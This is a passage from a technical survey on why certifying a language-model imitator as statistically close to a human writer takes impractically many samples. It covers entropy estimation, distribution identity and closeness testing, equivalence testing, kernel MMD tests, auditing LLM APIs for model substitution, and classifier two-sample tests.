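Better estimators are unlikely to change this much. According to *Data Amplification* (2019), the best possible general improvement over the plug-in estimate is equivalent to increasing the sample size from n to n log n. For a billion replies, that is roughly a twentyfold increase.

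The assumption is also hard to check. *Data Amplification* points out that no number of samples can establish how many outcomes are possible, because any number of outcomes could be too rare to appear. Researchers can estimate that number only by assuming that every possible outcome has at least some minimum probability. McAllester and Stratos add that when there are fewer possible outcomes than the N samples, the entropy can't exceed ln N. These methods therefore work where the entropy is small, but a certificate for 500-token replies requires showing that it is large.

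Another approach models text as a *Markov chain*, in which the next word depends only on the current state, such as the previous word or the previous three. *Entropy Rate Estimation for Markov Chains with Large State Space* (Han, Jiao and colleagues, 2018) shows that estimating the entropy rate of a chain with S states requires about S²/log S observations. The influence of the starting state must also fade reasonably quickly, since earlier work had shown that estimation is otherwise impossible.

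They applied their estimator to two collections of English text. Google's One Billion Words has about 740 million words, 2.4 million of them distinct. The formula would require about 390 billion words even if each word depended only on the one before it. They estimated the entropy of the next word, given the previous three, at 3.46 bits for this collection and 1.50 bits for the Penn Treebank, which has only 1.2 million words. The lower figure is probably a small-sample error, since three-word sequences seldom recur in such a small collection. The difference of nearly 2 bits per word is tens of thousands of times larger than a limit of 0.00002 nats per token.

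### Assumptions that exclude the hidden list

A secret list of 10^20 replies is an unrealistic model of how people answer letters. People who receive similar letters write similar replies, and their habits are much simpler than such a list. It would be reasonable to assume this when certifying a small divergence, but the certificate would then depend on the assumption as well as on the data.

*Smoothness* is one way to make the assumption precise. It limits how fast the probability of an answer can change as the context changes. Barber explains that known smoothness makes narrow intervals possible, but the amount of data needed depends on d, the number of numerical values that describe a context. Under a basic form of smoothness, halving the error takes 2^(d+2) times as much data, which is about 4,000 times as much when d is 10 and 5 × 10^30 times as much when d is 100. Language models typically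 use hundreds or thousands of values to represent a text. Smoothness is also doubtful for letters, since adding "not" can reverse the right reply.

Data can't fully make up for not knowing how smooth the probabilities are. An interval that must be right at a given context has to be wide enough for the roughest behaviour the evaluator allows, even if the real behaviour is much smoother. According to work that Barber reviews, an interval that only has to be right for most contexts can be narrower when the probabilities are smoother than assumed, but only up to twice the assumed minimum smoothness.

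The evaluator could also assume that people's behaviour has a short description. That would rule out the hidden list, which would take about 2 × 10^23 bits to write out, far more than anyone could remember. But a short program can have the same effect as the list. Suppose software samples from the network with a pseudorandom number generator, which computes all its numbers from a random 64-bit seed. The software can give at most 2^64, or 1.8 × 10^19, different replies to a letter, so their entropy is at most about 44 nats, although they look as varied as truly random ones. The evaluator would therefore also have to assume that people's behaviour doesn't work like a cipher. This is plausible, and learning theory offers more exact assumptions of this kind.

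*Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) instead replaces KL with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far samples from one distribution would have to move to match the other. Two sets of similar replies are then close even if they have no exact wording in common. This requires choosing a distance between replies in advance, and it treats two replies as nearly the same if they differ only by a small but disastrous detail. It also doesn't supply the KL that the imitation theorems need.

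The samples alone cannot confirm any assumption that rules out the hidden list, because a population with such a list would almost always produce the same samples. Evidence for such an assumption has to come from other sources, such as asking people the same question twice or studying how they write.

McAllester and Stratos suggest using estimates without a guarantee. To estimate the *mutual information* between two texts, meaning how much one reveals about the other, they train one network to predict a text alone and another to predict it from the related text, then subtract the second loss from the first. In an artificial test where the true value was 106.3 nats, a version of this method gave 104.2, while six methods based on lower bounds gave between 4.9 and 62.0. But when they paired news articles at random, so that the true value should have been about zero, the estimate was −2.4 bits.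 That error is about 1.6 nats, or 160 times epsilon.

It would be unreasonable to reject a certificate only because a secret list is logically possible, since all empirical science assumes that the world isn't arranged to fool us. But an epsilon of 0.01 nats also requires the absence of much more ordinary patterns. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base found regularities worth 138 nats over 2,250 bytes that Qwen2.5-72B had missed, and nobody knows how many others it missed. Suppose that in one reply out of 69, a habit determines whether the person writes "Hi" or "Hello", and the network hasn't learned it and gives each a 50% chance. Even if the network is perfect in every other respect, its forward KL is just over 0.01 nats per reply.

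## Testing whether human and imitator are the same source: sample sizes and burden of proof

Deciding whether two sources are the same can take far less data than measuring how far apart they are, but for whole replies it still takes far too much. A test can also pass a network simply because the sample was too small to reveal a difference, so it matters whether sameness or difference has to be proved.

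### Three kinds of test

In *identity testing*, the evaluator knows one distribution exactly and has only samples from the other. The test must be likely to accept if the two are identical, and likely to reject if the distance between them is at least some number e. If the distance is between zero and e, either answer is allowed. In *closeness testing*, the evaluator has only samples from both distributions. A *tolerant* test of either kind must also be likely to accept distributions that differ slightly.

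Identity testing suits an imitator because the evaluator can compute the imitator's probabilities but not the person's. If the imitator reasons privately before it replies, the evaluator cannot compute the exact probabilities of its replies and needs closeness testing instead.

### Counting repeats

The simplest identity test checks whether a source is uniform, meaning that all n outcomes are equally likely. Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues (2016), in *Collision-based Testers are Optimal for Uniformity and Closeness*, analyse a test that works as follows:

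1. Draw m samples, which form m(m − 1)/2 pairs.
2. Count the pairs in which both samples are the same.
3. Reject if the count is at least 1 + 3e² times what a uniform source would produce on average, where e is the total variation distance to detect.

Two samples from a uniform source over n outcomes match with probability 1/n, and samples from any other source match more often on average. Suppose there are a million possible outcomes, and the real source uses only half of them, equally often. Its distance from uniform is 0.5, so the test rejects uniformity when the number of matching pairs exceeds 1.75 times the average for a uniform source. With 20,000 samples, a uniform source would produce about 200 matching pairs and the real source about 400. The threshold is 350, and the real source's count typically varies by only about 20, so the test is almost always right even though the samples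 cover at most 2% of the possible outcomes.

The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of samples, so matches start to appear at around √n samples. This is the birthday paradox, in which 23 people are enough for an even chance that two share a birthday. With only 100 samples in the example, the expected number of matches is 0.005 from one source and 0.01 from the other. Either sample would almost certainly contain 100 different outcomes, so no test could tell the sources apart unless the tester knew which half was missing.

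A network's replies aren't equally likely, but the evaluator can split common replies into copies. Suppose a network answers "yes" half the time, and "no" and "maybe" a quarter of the time each. The evaluator splits "yes" into two versions, and tosses a coin to choose between them whenever the person says "yes". If the person matches the network, all four outcomes are equally likely. *Complexity of High-Dimensional Identity Testing with Coordinate Conditional Sampling* (Blanca, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses this technique and shows that it leaves the KL divergence unchanged.

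### Sample sizes for a 20-token reply

The table gives the known rates without constant factors, which can be large. In the example above, the proof for the collision test guarantees success only with 3.2 million samples. The last two columns apply the rates to a 20-token reply to one letter, with e close to 1. One column counts every sequence from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The other uses an *effective support*, the number of equally likely replies that would have the same entropy. At 2.56 nats per token, that is exp(51.2), or about 1.7 × 10^22.

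| Test | Samples needed | All 10^94 sequences | Effective support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | √n / e² | 10^47 | 10^11 |
| Closeness | the larger of n^(2/3) / e^(4/3) and √n / e² | 10^63 | 10^15 |
| Tolerant | n / log n | 10^92 | 3 × 10^20 |

Knowing the network's probabilities therefore reduces the sample about 5,000-fold compared with closeness testing, but identity testing still needs 10^11 replies, or about 16 from every person alive. An epsilon of 0.01 nats allows a total variation distance of up to 0.07, and detecting a distance that small takes 200 times as many replies, or about 3,300 per person. For a 500-token reply, the effective support is about 10^556, so even a crude identity test would take around 10^278 replies.

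The effective support is only a rough guide. *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (Canonne, Jain and colleagues, 2021) gives a more exact formula that depends on the known distribution. The formula leaves out the least likely outcomes, up to a total probability of about e, then raises each remaining probability to the power 2/3 and adds up the results. This gives unlikely replies extra weight, so the real requirement is probably higher than 10^11.

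These rates also assume that all the samples come from one source. Suppose that each of the 500 employees at one company always uses the same personal sign-off, while each of the 500 at another chooses at random between two personal sign-offs. An evaluator who asks each employee for one letter gets 500 different sign-offs from either company, although the second uses twice as many overall. *Testing with Non-identically Distributed Samples* (Garg, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2023) uses this construction to prove that one answer per person can require a sample proportional to n. Two answers per person restore the √n rate if the evaluator records who gave which answer. Picking a person at random for each sample also solves the problem, since some people then answer more than once.

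One answer per person can be enough if everyone differs from the network in the same direction. *Testing Properties of Multiple Distributions with Few Samples* (Aliakbarpour and Silwal, 2019) gives the example of prize wheels in a casino, which, if rigged, presumably all make the expensive prizes less likely. Employees may not all differ from the network in the same direction, since some may write "Hi" more often than it does and others less often.

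### The cost of accepting a slightly imperfect network

No real network will match a person exactly, so a useful test has to tolerate small differences. How much this costs depends on how the evaluator measures them. Daskalakis, Kamath and Wright (2017), in *Which Distribution Distances are Sublinearly Testable?*, worked out the cost for several measures. One is the *chi-squared divergence* from person p to network q:

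χ²(p, q) = Σ [p(x) − q(x)]² / q(x)

The table shows their results for tests that must reject whenever the total variation distance is at least e. The n/log n entries apply when e stays fixed as n grows.

| The test must accept | Identity testing | Closeness testing |
|---|---|---|
| Identical distributions only | √n / e² | the larger of n^(2/3) / e^(4/3) and √n / e² |
| Chi-squared up to e²/4 | √n / e² | n / log n |
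| KL up to e²/4 | n / log n | n / log n |
| Total variation up to e/2 | n / log n | n / log n |

In identity testing, chi-squared tolerance requires no extra samples because the test can estimate chi-squared divergence directly. For each outcome, the evaluator subtracts the count the network predicts from the observed count, squares the difference, corrects for chance and divides by the predicted count. The total averages m times the chi-squared divergence, apart from very unlikely outcomes, which the test checks separately.

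KL tolerance requires many more samples, which surprised the researchers because chi-squared and KL nearly agree, up to a constant factor, when two distributions are very similar. Their proof uses a uniform network, for which the forward KL is ln n minus the person's entropy. A test with KL tolerance must therefore distinguish high entropy from somewhat lower entropy, and Valiant and Valiant had already shown that this takes about n/log n samples.

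A limit on chi-squared is much stricter than the same limit on KL. If a person gives some reply once in 10,000 times and the network gives it once in a billion, that reply adds only about 0.001 nats to the forward KL but 10 to the chi-squared divergence. A network could easily be within 0.01 nats of a person and still fail a test that allows only a small chi-squared divergence.

In closeness testing, even chi-squared tolerance requires many samples. The proof uses two mixtures of samples from the two sources, chosen so that neither mixture gives any outcome more than twice the probability the other does. Chi-squared then behaves like the weaker distances, for which tolerance was already known to require many samples.

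Canonne and colleagues filled in the range between no tolerance and a lot of it. If an identity test must accept any total variation distance up to t, the required sample is, up to logarithmic factors,

√n / e² + (n / log n) × max[t/e², (t/e²)²]

The test can tolerate a small distance between human and imitator without needing a larger sample, but for a 20-token reply that distance is only about 10^−11. If the test must reject a distance of e = 0.07 and accept one of t = 0.035, t/e² is about 7, and the sample rises to roughly 10^22 replies. Human text gives little reason to hope that a network will come within 10^−11, because the larger networks in the comparison on August 2026 web pages were tens of nats apart over 2,250 bytes.

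### Why no test can detect every large KL

All these tests check for a large total variation distance. Checking a limit on forward KL requires a test that rejects whenever the KL is large, but Daskalakis and colleagues prove that no such test exists for any number of samples.

Suppose there are two possible replies, and the network always gives the first. If a person also always gives the first, the KL is zero. If a person gives the second with probability δ > 0, the KL is infinite, because the network gives that reply zero probability. Telling these two cases apart takes about 1/δ samples, and δ can be arbitrarily small, so no fixed number of samples is enough for every case.

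The proof depends on the network giving the second reply zero probability. Suppose the probability is one in five billion instead. The person would then have to give that reply about once in 1,400 times for the KL to reach 0.01 nats, and a few thousand samples would probably reveal it. A minimum probability, or *floor*, therefore makes a large forward KL testable.

Blanca and colleagues prove this for any number of outcomes. If the network gives each of k outcomes a probability of at least η, then detecting a forward KL of ε takes, up to a constant, the smaller of

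1 / (ε√η)  and  √k ln(1/η) / ε²

samples. They also show that a lower floor unavoidably raises the cost in the worst case.

A developer can create a floor by mixing a little uniform noise into the network's predictions. Mixing in 1% gives each of 50,000 tokens a probability of at least one in five million, but it can add about 0.01 nats of forward KL per token, which is 500 times the allowance of 0.00002. Mixing in 0.001% uses at most half the allowance and lowers the floor to one in five billion.

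With that lower floor, detecting a divergence of 0.00002 nats takes about 3.5 billion human answers in a single context. That is about 80 times fewer than the 290 billion needed to estimate the entropy to the same precision, but still nearly 10 million hours of work at ten seconds per answer. For whole replies, the floor makes KL testable in principle but not in practice. The probability of the least likely 20-token sequence is now about 10^−194, and even the formula that needs fewer samples requires more than 10^50.

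The floor doesn't help with reverse KL, which concerns replies that the network gives and the person doesn't. A floor would have to apply to the person's probabilities, but there may be replies a trusted person would never give.

### Which side has to prove its case

An ordinary significance test assumes that the person and the network are the same (the *null hypothesis*) and rejects that assumption only if the data would be surprising under it. The test's *power* is its chance of detecting a real difference. When power is low, failing to find a difference is little evidence that there isn't one.

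Suppose an evaluator collects a million human replies of 20 tokens and counts repeats. If the person matches the network, the chance of any repeat is about 3 in 100 billion. If the person uses only half of the network's replies, the chance is about 6 in 100 billion. The network passes the test almost every time in both cases, so a pass gives almost no evidence about which is true.

A large enough sample causes the opposite problem, because an identity test will then reject every real network, even one whose only fault is using slightly too many commas. Canonne and colleagues note that statisticians have long criticised null hypotheses of exact equality for reasons like this, and recommend a null hypothesis that covers a range of distributions.

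Drug regulators instead put the burden of proof on the company claiming that two drugs are equivalent. To sell a generic drug, a company has to show that the body absorbs it about as well as the original. The null hypothesis is that the two drugs differ by more than a set margin, usually a ratio of average absorption below 80% or above 125%. The company must reject both possibilities using *two one-sided tests*, each with at most a 5% chance of error. Passing both is the same as having a 90% confidence interval for the ratio entirely between 80% and 125%.

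An interval from 85% to 106% would pass, but one from 70% to 129% would fail, even though an ordinary significance test would find no difference between the drugs. A small trial gives a wide interval, so a company can't win approval by collecting too little data. Statisticians call this *equivalence testing*, but computer scientists often use that name for closeness testing.

The null hypothesis would be that the imitator's forward KL is at least 0.01 nats per reply. One test is enough because KL can't be negative. The imitator would pass only if a 95% upper confidence limit on its KL were below 0.01. If its real KL were 0.005 and the evaluator could read the person's probabilities, about 2,500 human replies would give it an 80% chance of passing. With only samples, the problem is at least as hard as distinguishing a small KL from a large total variation distance. Distinguishing them takes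 on the order of n/log n samples, where n is the effective support size, or about 10^553 samples for a 500-token reply.

A single feature of the replies is much easier to test. Suppose the person and the network each grant refunds in 30% of replies. Showing that the two rates are within 7 percentage points of each other takes about 370 human replies, if each one-sided test has a 5% error rate and the network has an 80% chance of passing. Showing that they are within 1 point takes about 18,000 replies. A network that passes this test may still differ from the person on features nobody tested.

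An identity test can also put the burden of proof on the network, provided that its sample is large enough to guarantee high power. Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Identity Testing with High Probability*, study tests that wrongly reject a perfect match with probability at most δ, and wrongly accept a distance of e or more with probability at most δ. A pass is then real evidence that the distance is below e. The required sample is proportional to

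[√(n ln(1/δ)) + ln(1/δ)] / e²

When n is large, reducing δ from one in three to one in a million takes only about 3.5 times as many samples. Repeating the test and taking a majority vote would take about 13 times as many. The large number of possible replies therefore adds far more to the sample size than the demand for high confidence does. The guarantee still concerns total variation distance, and a good but imperfect network may fail the test.

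### Asking people for more than samples

The evaluator needs far fewer samples if they can learn more from the person than their writing alone. *Testing probability distributions underlying aggregated data* (Canonne and Rubinfeld, 2014) studies *dual access*, in which the evaluator can draw samples and also look up the probability of any outcome. Closeness testing then takes about 1/e samples and lookups, however many outcomes there are. The test draws outcomes and checks whether the two sources give them the same probability. Tolerant testing takes about 1/(e − t)² samples and lookups, so distinguishing a distance of 0.035 from 0.07 would take around 800, up to a constant. The tolerant method still works if the probabilities it looks up are slightly off.

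The developers of two networks can give each other this access, but people can't tell an evaluator how likely they were to write a particular 20-token reply. Most of Ren and colleagues' players found even betting on the next character too much work. Canonne and Rubinfeld point out that Google has published counts of five-word sequences along with the texts they came from. That gives dual access to short phrases in a collection, but not to one person's replies.

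With *conditional sampling*, the evaluator can choose a set of outcomes and draw a sample from only that set, with their relative probabilities unchanged. *Faster Algorithms for Testing under Conditional Sampling* (Falahatgar, Jafarpour and colleagues, 2018) shows that identity testing then takes about 1/e² queries, up to logarithmic factors in 1/e, regardless of n.

For example, suppose the network gives every reply the same probability, while the person gives half of the replies 10% more than that and the other half 10% less. If an evaluator picks two replies at random, there is about an even chance that they come from different halves. When the person must choose between two such replies, they pick the one they favor 55% of the time, while the network would pick it 50% of the time. A few hundred to a few thousand choices are enough to detect this difference, even if there are 10^22 possible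 replies.

People probably couldn't answer such questions correctly. If someone writes one reply three times in a million and another once in a million, they would have to choose the first 75% of the time to answer correctly. They would more likely choose the better reply every time, so their choices would show which reply they prefer rather than how often they would write each one.

People can more naturally continue a text that someone else started. Blanca and colleagues' method for this kind of access works as follows:

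1. Take a complete human reply and cut it off at a random point.
2. Ask for the next token many times, and test the answers against the network's probabilities.
3. Repeat with other replies and cut-off points. Some rounds check many beginnings for large differences, and others check a few beginnings for small ones.

This works because, by the chain rule, a large KL for the whole reply means that the KL for the next token is large enough at enough of the cut-off points. For 500-token replies, an epsilon of 0.01 nats and a floor of one in five billion, the method takes about 3.5 billion answers, not counting constants and a logarithmic factor of perhaps a thousand. That is far fewer than 10^278, but still out of reach. The method is also guaranteed to pass a network only if the network is perfect. An equivalence test would require estimating the KL to within 0.01 nats, which takes about 6 ×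 10^18 answers by their method, again not counting such factors.

Filling in a single missing token is easier, but a test based on it can miss large differences. Suppose a network replies "yes, yes" half the time and "no, no" the other half, while the person replies "yes, yes" 90% of the time and "no, no" the other 10%. If either word is missing, both will always fill it in by repeating the remaining word. Blanca and colleagues prove that single-token answers and ordinary samples are together enough to test whether the two sources match if the network satisfies *approximate tensorization of entropy*, which roughly means that differences between whole replies must show up in single tokens. *Sampling and Identity-Testing Without Approximate Tensorization of Entropy* (2025) extends the result to known mixtures of such distributions by also checking how often each part of the mixture occurs.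 Nobody has shown that a language model satisfies either condition.

Asking people to continue a text also gives the wrong answer if the demonstrator is a group. Suppose the group is two colleagues, one who always starts replies with "Yes" and one who always starts with "No". Only the first could have written a reply that begins with "Yes", so only that colleague's continuations count. If the evaluator gives this beginning to a randomly chosen colleague, half of the continuations will come from someone who would never have written it, and a perfect imitator of the pair could fail the test. To avoid this, the evaluator would have to choose each colleague in proportion to their probability of writing the beginning, which nobody can look up.

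## Kernel two-sample tests in high dimensions

Counting repeated replies doesn't work when replies are long, because no two are the same. A *kernel two-sample test* instead measures how similar the replies are, so it can detect a difference between a person and a network even when every reply is unique.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

A *kernel* k(x, y) is a function that gives the similarity of two replies as a number. If each reply is described by a list of numbers, a common choice is the Gaussian kernel:

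k(x, y) = exp(−distance² / 2γ²)

This is 1 for identical replies and falls towards 0 as they get further apart. The *bandwidth*, γ, sets how quickly it falls.

A kernel implicitly places every reply at a point in a space that may have infinitely many dimensions. The average position of a source's replies is its *mean embedding*. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, compare two sources by the distance between their mean embeddings, the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD). The name comes from an equivalent definition: the largest difference between the two sources in the average of any function from a certain family of smooth functions. Calculating its square requires only average similarities. With m human replies x and n generated replies y, the estimate is

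MMD² ≈ Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) / [m(m − 1)] + Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) / [n(n − 1)] − 2 Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ) / (mn)

The first two sums leave out each reply's similarity to itself. This makes the estimate correct on average, though it can come out negative.

A *permutation test* checks whether the estimate is larger than chance would produce:

1. Calculate the estimate for the real samples.
2. Pool all the replies, shuffle them and deal them into two groups of the original sizes.
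3. Calculate the estimate for the shuffled groups, and repeat many times.
4. Find the share of shuffles with an estimate at least as large as the real one. If this share, the p-value, is below 5%, reject the hypothesis that the sources are the same.

Suppose an evaluator describes each reply only by its length. Four of the person's replies have 80, 90, 100 and 110 words, and four of the network's have 130, 140, 150 and 160. With a bandwidth of 30 words, the average similarity is 0.84 between two of the person's replies, 0.84 between two of the network's, and 0.30 between one of each. The estimate is 0.84 + 0.84 − 2 × 0.30 = 1.08. There are 70 ways to assign the eight replies to two labeled groups of four, and only the real assignment and the one with the labels swapped give an estimate this large. The p-value is therefore 2/70, about 3%, so the test rejects equality even though no length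 occurs twice.

The test needs only samples and a measure of similarity, so it also works for a network that reasons privately before it replies. With a Gaussian kernel, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Gretton and colleagues also prove that the estimation error doesn't grow with the *dimension*, the number of values that describe each reply. Their bound applies to a version of the estimate that includes each reply's similarity to itself. With 10,000 replies from each source and a kernel between 0 and 1, that version is within 0.08 of the true MMD at least 95% of the time, in any dimension.

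### The same divergence in more dimensions

A small estimation error doesn't help if the true MMD is even smaller. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) show in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* that this happens as the dimension grows.

Gretton and colleagues reported good results on high-dimensional data, and in one artificial example their test even improved as the dimension rose. Reddi and colleagues point out that such results depend on how the difference between the sources changes with dimension. They propose holding the KL divergence between the sources fixed as the dimension rises, so that the problem becomes neither easier nor harder.

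The table applies their formula to two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 in every dimension. It covers two cases, in which the means differ by 1 either in a single dimension or in every dimension. The bandwidth is the square root of the number of dimensions.

| Dimension | KL, one value shifted (nats) | MMD², one value shifted | KL, every value shifted (nats) | MMD², every value shifted |
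|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.033 | 5 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.0036 | 50 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.00037 | 500 | 0.29 |

MMD² holds steady when every value shifts, but only because the KL grows a hundredfold. If the KL stays at 0.5 nats, MMD² shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the dimension. At 1,000 dimensions, the MMD is then 0.019, well below the 0.08 margin of error.

The permutation test is more sensitive than that worst-case margin suggests, but it also loses sensitivity as the number of dimensions grows. By a rough calculation, detecting the single shift 80% of the time takes about 80 replies from each source at 100 dimensions and 230 at 1,000. The required sample grows faster for other differences. If the sources differ in the variance of one value instead of its average, it rises about thirtyfold between 100 and 1,000 dimensions.

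Reddi and colleagues simulated both kinds of difference, as well as shifted Laplace distributions, which have a sharper peak and heavier tails than normal ones. Power fell with dimension in every case, for every bandwidth they tried. For the shifted normal distributions, power was highest with the common rule of setting the bandwidth to the median distance between all pairs of samples. A much smaller bandwidth makes almost every pair look completely different. With a bandwidth of 1 at 100 dimensions, for instance, the MMD² for the single shift would be about 4 × 10^−25. For the Laplace distributions, with a kernel of the same shape, bandwidths larger than the median gave higher power.

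A very large bandwidth has a different drawback, because the test then compares little more than averages. *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) tested kernels on two distributions with the same average, placed on alternating corners of a hypercube like the black and white squares of a checkerboard. As the dimension grew, the kernels closest to comparing averages lost power first. By dimension 16, where each distribution was spread over 32,768 corners, none of the kernels could detect the difference from 100 points per sample.

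### Better kernels and their costs

One remedy is to learn the kernel from data. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, train a neural network to define similarity so as to maximise the test's power. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* describes the usual procedure, in which the evaluator chooses the kernel that maximises the estimated MMD² divided by its standard deviation, then runs the test on separate data. The learned kernel can depend only on the few features that differ.

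The human replies used to train the kernel can't also be used for the test. Training can also find only differences in the training sample, so a reply that the imitator gives once in 10,000 times will probably not affect the kernel.

Another remedy is to run the test with several kernels and combine the results. *Power Studies For Two-Sample and Goodness-of-Fit Methods For Multivariate Data* describes a version with ten bandwidths. This avoids guessing the right bandwidth, but each kernel has to meet a stricter threshold, since ten tests at the 5% level would produce too many false alarms. Setting the thresholds takes extra computation. *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (2026) used two sets of 1,999 resamples and 50 rounds of adjustment for MMDAgg, a widely used method of this kind.

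Adding kernels doesn't always add much information. *DUAL* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2025) found that kernels trained separately for power can end up nearly the same. Its method rewards differences between kernels, but the paper also found that the most varied kernels aren't the most powerful individually.

Computing time also limits the sample size. The standard test compares every pair of replies, so 10,000 from each source make about 200 million pairs. In speed tests in *ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026), the kernel test ran out of memory at smaller sample sizes than a test based on each point's nearest neighbours. *A Martingale Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2025) describes a version of the kernel test that needs less computation but has slightly less power.

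For text, the most important choice is how to turn a reply into numbers. Embeddings from a language model put replies with similar meanings close together, which can make some differences much easier to find. But the test can then detect only differences that the embedding preserves. If "Hi" and "Hello" have the same embedding, the test can't detect that the person prefers one and the network the other, whatever the kernel or amount of data. Like MAUVE's clusters, embeddings can hide almost all of the KL divergence. Reducing the embedding to fewer values makes the test more sensitive to the differences that remain, but discards others.

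In practice, these tests can often distinguish human text from language model text. *Does a Large Language Model Really Speak in Human-Like Language?* (2025) compared one-sentence texts written by people with generated ones, and in most cases rejected the hypothesis that the two distributions were equal. These rejections refute a perfect match, but they don't measure the KL divergence.

### Checking which model a company is serving

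A more practical use of kernel tests is comparing one language model with another. Many companies sell access to the same public models through an *API*, a service that receives prompts and returns text. A company can save money by quietly serving a cheaper version, such as one that stores the model's parameters less precisely (*quantization*).

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) detect this in *Model Equality Testing* by comparing the API's replies with replies from a trusted copy of the model. Their kernel gives two replies to different prompts a similarity of zero. For two replies to the same prompt, it counts the positions where both have the same token.

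They tested the method on 25 prompts that asked for a continuation of a Wikipedia passage, taking ten replies of up to 50 tokens from each source for each prompt. Its median power was 77.4% against quantized models and models with a hidden watermark in their text. A kernel that counted only identical replies did much worse, because such replies were rare. They also checked 31 combinations of company and model from the summer of 2024, and 11 failed the test. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

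The test's power varied a lot between models. It always detected 8-bit quantization of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. For Gemma 2 9B, it flagged a difference 6% of the time, the same rate as when the model had not been changed. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, likewise found that power stayed below 20% for quantized versions of a smaller model.

Later methods make more use of the trusted copy. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) takes one reply per prompt from the API and ranks it among many from the trusted copy by how unexpected its tokens are to the trusted model. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. The test had more power than the MMD test with the same number of API requests.

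*API-TAIL* (2026) addresses the differences between honest companies, which choose different temperatures, repetition penalties and default instructions. It recalibrated the earlier tests to accept these differences. With 200 requests, the recalibrated MMD and rank tests both had zero power to detect a company that answered 10% of requests with a different model. The paper's new method first adjusts for the overall temperature, then counts individual replies that are very improbable under the claimed model. In the four main comparisons, it detected 10% substitution between 33% and 100% of the time.

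Comparing an imitator with a person is harder than checking a company's model against a trusted copy. A trusted copy can answer the same prompt thousands of times, but a person usually answers each letter once, so Gao and colleagues' kernel would have no pairs of human replies to the same letter to compare. No imitator will match a person exactly, either, whereas an honest company can serve exactly the right model.

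Zhu and colleagues' method could work with one human reply per letter if the evaluator ranked that reply among many from the imitator. But it would not distinguish the clerk with the hidden rule from a network that approves each payment request with probability 50%, because the network assigns the same probability to every decision the clerk makes.

### What a small MMD implies about KL

For a kernel with values between 0 and 1, MMD² is never larger than the KL divergence in either direction, so a large MMD rules out a small KL. If an evaluator could show that MMD² is at least 0.02, the KL would be at least 0.02 nats, twice the 0.01 nats allowed per reply.

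The reverse doesn't hold, because some kernels miss even large differences. The kernel that Gao and colleagues used compares only how often each token appears at each position. A network that chose every token independently, using the person's own frequencies for that prompt and position, would write gibberish, but its MMD from the person would be zero.

With a Gaussian kernel on a description that keeps every detail, MMD² would be above zero but could be tiny. Suppose a network matches a person except that it never gives one particular reply, which the person gives once in 1,000. MMD² is then at most 2 × 10⁻⁶, while the forward KL is infinite. If the only difference is instead that one in 10,000 of the network's replies causes a disaster the person would never cause, MMD² is at most 2 × 10⁻⁸ and the reverse KL is infinite.

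An evaluator can prove from samples that the MMD is small without making assumptions about the sources, which isn't possible for KL. With 10,000 replies from each source, the evaluator could often show that the MMD is below about 0.1, because the error bound doesn't depend on dimension. In *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025) develop tests for whether two sources are within a chosen distance. Such tests can't use the permutation method, because shuffling is justified only if the sources are identical. Zhou and colleagues also found that some pairs of distributions are easier to tell apart than others with the same MMD, so they divide MMD² by a quantity that depends on how spread out the sources are.

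No such adjustment turns an upper bound on MMD into an upper bound on KL. The population that picks its replies from a hidden list of 10^20 drawn from the network is at least 1,234 nats from the network in forward KL. But its mean embedding is the average of the embeddings of 10^20 random draws from the network, so with a kernel between 0 and 1, MMD² would typically be at most about 10^−20.

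## Trained classifiers and human judges as tests of closeness

A kernel test can detect only the differences that its measure of similarity reflects. A classifier can instead learn from examples which features separate a person's replies from a network's. If it can then identify the source of new replies better than chance, the two distributions differ, and its accuracy gives a lower bound on the difference. According to *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023), the idea of measuring divergence by a classifier's error rate goes back to the 1950s and 1960s.

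### Training on one half, testing on the other

Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, analyse the following procedure:

1. Collect equal numbers of human and generated replies, and label each with its source.
2. Shuffle them and split them into a training set and a test set, for example half and half.
3. Train a classifier on the training set to predict the source.
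4. Measure its accuracy on the test set.
5. Compare that accuracy with guessing. If the sources are identical, every prediction is a coin toss, so the accuracy on n test replies averages 50%, with a standard deviation of 0.5/√n.

The test replies have to be new to the classifier, because it could memorise the ones it trained on. The person and the network should also answer the same kinds of letters, or the classifier might learn to tell the letters apart instead of the replies.

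If the classifier's true accuracy is 55%, Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula implies that about 620 test replies give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. At 51%, it takes about 15,500. These numbers don't depend on reply length, but longer replies can make it harder to train a good classifier. Using more replies for training improves the classifier but leaves fewer for the test.

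In one experiment, Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared machine-learning papers from different subject areas. Their classifier, a neural network with only 20 hidden units, detected the difference in every trial for all five pairs of areas, using 138 to 394 test papers. A kernel test that compared every pair of papers detected it in 88% to 100% of trials.

### What an accuracy of 55% proves

Let A be the set of replies that the classifier attributes to the network. The classifier is right about a share q(A) of the network's replies and 1 − p(A) of the person's. The average of these two shares is its *balanced accuracy*:

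a = ½ [q(A) + 1 − p(A)], so q(A) − p(A) = 2a − 1

Since A is one event, the total variation distance is at least this difference:

TV(p, q) ≥ 2a − 1

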